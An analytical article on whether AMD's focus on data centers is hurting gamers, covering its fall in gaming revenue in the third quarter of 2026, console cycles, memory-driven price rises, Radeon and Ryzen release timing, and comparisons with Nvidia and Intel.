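AMD's gaming revenue fell 40% year over year to $773 million in the third quarter of 2026. AMD attributed the drop mainly to console chips, and Su said on the November call that AMD had expected the decline at this point in the console cycle, according to 东方财富网.

AMD designs a chip for a console, and Sony or Microsoft buys it for as long as that console is on sale. Demand is strong for a few years and then weakens, because by then most people who want the console have one. Sony shipped 20.8 million PlayStation 5s in the year to March 2024 and 18.5 million the following year. The PlayStation 5 and the Xbox Series X and S came out in November 2020, so they were days away from turning six when Su gave her interview. The previous PlayStation and Xbox were seven years old when these consoles replaced them.

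AMD had been predicting the decline for months. In February 2026, Su told analysts to expect a significant double-digit fall in semi-custom revenue that year, because the consoles were entering their seventh year. In August, AMD said gaming would continue to decline, as Roach reported. The age of the consoles was enough to predict a large fall, so critics who blame AMD's data center strategy need evidence beyond the fall itself.

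The comparison with 2025 also makes the fall look worse. Gaming revenue was $462 million in the third quarter of 2024, when Su called AMD "data center first" at the Goldman Sachs conference. A year later it had nearly tripled to about $1.3 billion, which would be odd if the ranking determined gaming revenue. Even after the 40% fall, it was 67% higher than in the quarter when she made the remark.

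Data centers did contribute to the decline by raising hardware prices. Consoles normally get cheaper as they age, which attracts buyers who were waiting for a lower price. This time, prices for consoles, handheld gaming PCs and graphics cards have risen sharply because AI data centers are buying up memory and other components, according to TechSpot. TechSpot blames the shortage for most of the fall in gaming revenue, while AMD blames the age of the consoles. Both probably matter, and AMD does not publish the figures that would separate their effects. But memory would have become expensive even if AMD had put gaming first, because AMD buys only a small part of the world's supply.

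AMD's gaming graphics revenue also fell over the year, which is harder to explain away because graphics cards have no seven-year cycle. Graphics probably accounted for less than half of the $0.5 billion drop in gaming revenue, or at most about $260 million, since AMD attributed the drop mainly to semi-custom chips.

Sell-through of Radeon cards rose from the second quarter to the third, which is mildly encouraging but does not offset the annual decline. AMD gave no figure for the increase, and graphics cards often sell better in late summer than in spring.

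### The next consoles

AMD's work on future consoles is some of the best evidence that it intends to stay in gaming, because those products are still years from making money. In June 2025, Microsoft announced that it would design the chips for its next Xbox devices with AMD. Su told analysts in February 2026 that development of the new Xbox chip was going well enough to support a 2027 launch.

Sony and AMD presented some of their joint work in October 2025. It included new hardware for ray tracing, which calculates how light moves through a scene, and a better way to run the small AI models that sharpen a game's picture. Mark Cerny, the lead designer of Sony's recent consoles, said he hoped to bring the technology to a future console in a few years. According to an unconfirmed press report from early 2026, Sony was considering delaying the console to 2028 or 2029 because of memory prices.

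New consoles would probably increase AMD's gaming revenue again, even if its data center revenue were still growing much faster. A delay to the consoles would prolong the weak period and could look as if AMD were withdrawing from gaming, although the console makers, not AMD, choose when to launch.

Console chips are less reassuring for people who play on PCs. AMD could keep designing them under contract for customers committed to buying them, and still stop making Radeon cards, for which it has to find buyers itself. But console chips and Radeon cards share much of their graphics technology, so as long as AMD develops new graphics designs for Sony and Microsoft, a Radeon card based on them costs less to develop than one designed from scratch.

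### Are there fewer new products?

AMD released few graphics cards in 2026. TechSpot counts one main new desktop model, the RX 9050, which it gave a score of 30. The card has 8 gigabytes of memory in some retail markets and only 4 in some prebuilt PCs. AMD also began selling the RX 9070 GRE outside China.

That is a thin year, but AMD had a similar one at the same stage of the previous generation. In early 2024, before Su made the "data center first" remark at Goldman Sachs, AMD launched one new desktop card, the RX 7600 XT, and brought the RX 7900 GRE from China to the rest of the world. AMD tends to release most of a generation's cards in the first year or so and then fill in gaps. The poor quality of the RX 9050 stands out more than the number of launches in 2026.

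Gamers did better with processors. In January 2026, AMD announced the Ryzen 7 9850X3D, a successor to what it called the best gaming processor on the market.

Buyers of cheap PCs have more reason to worry. According to the summary in 东方财富网, AMD is focusing on business PCs and expensive consumer models, and deliberately staying out of price wars at the low end. This is almost the reverse of Huynh's plan for Radeon in 2024, which was to gain market share with lower prices.

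### Are products arriving later?

Processors provide the clearest sign that "data center first" affects gamers. AMD used to release each new processor design for desktop PCs before it released the server version:

| Design | First desktop Ryzen | First EPYC | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 4 | September 2022 | November 2022 | Desktop, by about two months |
| Zen 5 | August 2024 | October 2024 | Desktop, by about two months |
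| Zen 6 | Expected in 2027 | July 2026 | Server, by about six months or more |

TechSpot expects consumer Zen 6 processors in 2027. Even if they arrive in January, gamers will get the new design about six months after server customers, whereas previously they got it about two months before them.

AMD (2025) had already scheduled its next major generation of PC processors for 2027 in investor slides from November 2025, so this change was not a response to the events of autumn 2026. Putting server chips first also makes business sense, because the first chips from a new manufacturing process are scarce and server customers pay more for them, but it is what gamers mean when they say that data centers come first.

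AMD's graphics schedule is less clear. The RX 6000, RX 7000 and RX 9000 series came out in November 2020, December 2022 and March 2025, with gaps of 25 and 27 months. Another 27-month gap would end in June 2027. Leakers have generally pointed to 2027 for the next generation, which would be roughly on schedule, but they are often wrong about dates, and AMD could wait until memory gets cheaper. If no new generation has appeared by early 2028, the gap will be almost three years, and the complaint that AMD is neglecting Radeon will be much stronger.

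### Are Radeon cards getting more expensive?

AMD's graphics cards are selling above list price, though so far by less than Nvidia's. In a survey of ten countries for the fourth quarter of 2026, TechSpot found that the 16 GB RX 9060 XT cost on average about $200 more than its list price of $350. Nvidia's closest competing card, the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, cost about $300 more than its list price of $429.

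| Card | List price | Average price, late 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RX 9060 XT 16 GB | $350 | about $550 | 57% |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB | $429 | about $729 | 70% |

The Radeon is therefore about $180 cheaper than its rival, compared with $80 at list prices. This makes it a better value relative to its rival than before, although a buyer who sees only the Radeon's price would conclude that AMD had become greedy.

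Higher memory prices could explain the entire $200 increase. Sixteen gigabytes of DDR5 cost PC makers about $208 more in autumn 2026 than at the end of 2025, though graphics cards use a different type of memory, whose price may have changed by a different amount.

Some of this cost reaches card makers through AMD, which often sells them the graphics chip and memory together. Reports that AMD was raising the price of these bundles have circulated since late 2025, but they are hard to check because neither AMD nor the card makers publish these prices. If AMD raised its prices by more than its memory costs rose, that would suggest it was making gamers pay more because it could, but retail prices show no sign of this.

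### Radeon's share of the market

AMD shipped about 7% of new desktop graphics cards in late 2025 and Nvidia about 92%, by the usual industry estimate. AMD had room to grow in 2026 because Nvidia was short of chips. TechSpot reported that card makers in China were running out of chips for Nvidia's RTX 50 series and that distributors were promoting the old RTX 3060 instead.

According to another PC Format headline, Radeon cards had outsold Nvidia's GeForce cards, with a $700 price difference and better availability. Comparisons like this usually come from a single shop or country, so they can't replace the worldwide estimate. In 2025, for example, AMD's RX 9070 series took nearly half the market in Japan, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Dr. Lisa Su*, but didn't come close to that share worldwide.

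Su's response to demand for the RX 9070 is better evidence of her intentions. She said AMD was "increasing manufacturing to ensure more gamers can access our GPUs" months after she had called the company data center first at Goldman Sachs, so in 2025 being data center first was compatible with making more gaming cards. Increasing production would be harder in 2026, when memory is much scarcer, but Nvidia's shortage gives AMD an unusual opportunity, which it would try to use if it still wanted gaming market share.

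### Software for older cards

A graphics card depends on software long after its owner buys it. Drivers make new games run properly, and upscaling can make an old card last another year or two by letting it draw games at a lower resolution and using AI to fill in the missing detail.

AMD's record with gamers is mixed. When it launched its FSR 4 upscaler in March 2025, it officially supported only the new RX 9000 cards, which disappointed people who had recently bought an RX 7000. In October 2025, AMD moved the RX 5000 and RX 6000 series to a "maintenance mode" with fewer new features. After owners objected, AMD assured them that the cards would still get support for new games. More recently, according to TechSpot, AMD fixed a driver bug that had been putting a heavy load on SSDs.

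Owners of older cards have some reason to feel neglected. But AMD made the decisions that upset them a year or more before the November interview, and it was still maintaining the drivers.

### Would Nvidia or Intel treat gamers better?

Gamers who want to punish AMD for putting data centers first have few alternatives. Nvidia depends on data centers far more than AMD does, and Intel, which still makes most of its money from PCs, has also been favoring its server customers.

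| Company | Quarter | Data center share of revenue | Gaming and PC share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | November 2025 to January 2026 | 91% | 5% (gaming) |
| AMD | July to September 2026 | 64% | 22% (PC processors) and 6% (gaming) |
| Intel | October to December 2025 | 35% | 60% (mainly PC processors) |

The Nvidia and Intel figures are older than AMD's, and data centers have probably become more important to both companies since then.

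A company can earn nine-tenths of its revenue from data centers and still lead in gaming, as Nvidia does. Gaming's 5% share of Nvidia's revenue came to $3.7 billion in one quarter, almost five times AMD's gaming revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Nvidia makes the fastest gaming cards. This weakens the argument that AMD must be leaving gaming because its data center business has outgrown its gaming business. The comparison also makes AMD look worse in one respect, since Nvidia has kept making flagship cards and AMD hasn't.

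Nvidia has been better than AMD at supporting older cards. In January 2026 it released DLSS 4.5, an improved version of its upscaler, for every generation of its RTX cards, including those from 2018, although the oldest ones run it more slowly. But Nvidia has had more trouble than AMD supplying new cards. In early 2026 the press reported that it was cutting production of gaming chips and planned no new ones that year. Nvidia responded that it was still shipping all its GeForce models and that memory was scarce.

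Intel is a realistic alternative to AMD for processors. In March 2026 it released the Core Ultra 7 270K Plus, a desktop processor with more cores than its predecessor, for $299. In graphics, Intel sells only about 1% of new desktop cards, and its B580, released in December 2024, is a budget card with a list price of $249. Buyers who leave AMD because it puts data centers first would find much the same policy at Intel, which was prioritizing server processors over cheap PC ones in late 2025.

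Console players have the least choice. AMD supplies the chips for the PlayStation 5 and the current Xbox, and TechSpot also lists three popular handhelds that use AMD chips: the Steam Deck, the ROG Xbox Ally X and the Legion Go 2. The main alternative is Nintendo's Switch 2, which has an Nvidia chip.

This lack of alternatives means that the practical choice for most buyers still depends on price and performance, and a mid-range Radeon currently compares well on price. But the lack of alternatives doesn't show that AMD treats gamers well. If anything, a company has less reason to look after customers who can't easily leave.

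### Was Su only talking to investors?

Hunt argued that Su was telling investors where the money is. If so, AMD can be data center first and still care about gaming, and Su would have emphasized data centers to investors even if the company had ambitious plans for Radeon.

Su was speaking to investors, which explains why she left gamers out but also makes her ranking more believable. She has the most reason to be accurate with investors because they can sue a company that misleads them about its business, while gamers can do very little about an exaggerated post on X. Her statement to investors that AMD is data center first is therefore a better guide to what AMD will do than AMD Japan's statement to gamers that it values its interactions with them above all else.

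### Do gamers benefit from server chips?

Because Turin and desktop Ryzen share a chip, much of what AMD spends on designing server processors also improves gaming PCs. The main advantage of AMD's best gaming processors, the X3D line, is stacked memory that its engineers developed for EPYC server processors. They then discovered that it made many games run much faster, so gamers might never have got it if AMD had no server business.

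The weakness of this defense is that sharing can also hurt gamers. Server customers can outbid PC buyers for the shared chips. They also have more influence over the design because they bring in more money. They tend to want many cores that use little power, while most games run best on a few very fast ones. With Zen 6, gamers will also get the shared work later than server customers.

AMD is unlikely to stop making Ryzen processors, because they share core designs with its server chips. Once AMD has paid to design the cores for servers, selling them to PC users as well costs relatively little.

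### Will data center profits pay for better gaming products?

Graphics chips are expensive to develop, and AMD's data center business makes about five times as much operating income as its PC and gaming businesses combined. Some of that money can pay for research that gaming products also use.

AMD's plan to combine its graphics designs makes this more plausible. In 2020 it split them into RDNA, for games, and CDNA, for data centers, and in 2024 it announced that it would merge them again as UDNA. According to *AMD doesn’t want to play games*, Huynh said the split had let AMD optimize each design for its purpose but had made things very difficult for developers. With one design, a programmer could write AI software on a Radeon card at home and run it on Instinct accelerators in a data center. This gives AMD a commercial reason to keep Radeon cards in people's PCs, since programmers who learn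 on them could become Instinct customers.

The money may not reach gamers, though. AMD doesn't publish its research spending by segment, and the Data Center segment has been earning more than twice as much profit per dollar of revenue as Client and Gaming. Managers would therefore have good reason to assign new engineers to data centers. *AMD is turning its back on flagship gaming GPUs* described the merged design as aimed at AI first, so the design may devote chip space to features that do little for games.

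The first Radeon cards with the merged design will be a good test of whether gamers benefit from research that data centers paid for. Gamers will have benefited if the cards run games much faster for the same price. If most of the improvement is in AI work, gamers will have paid for features that AMD designed mainly for other customers.
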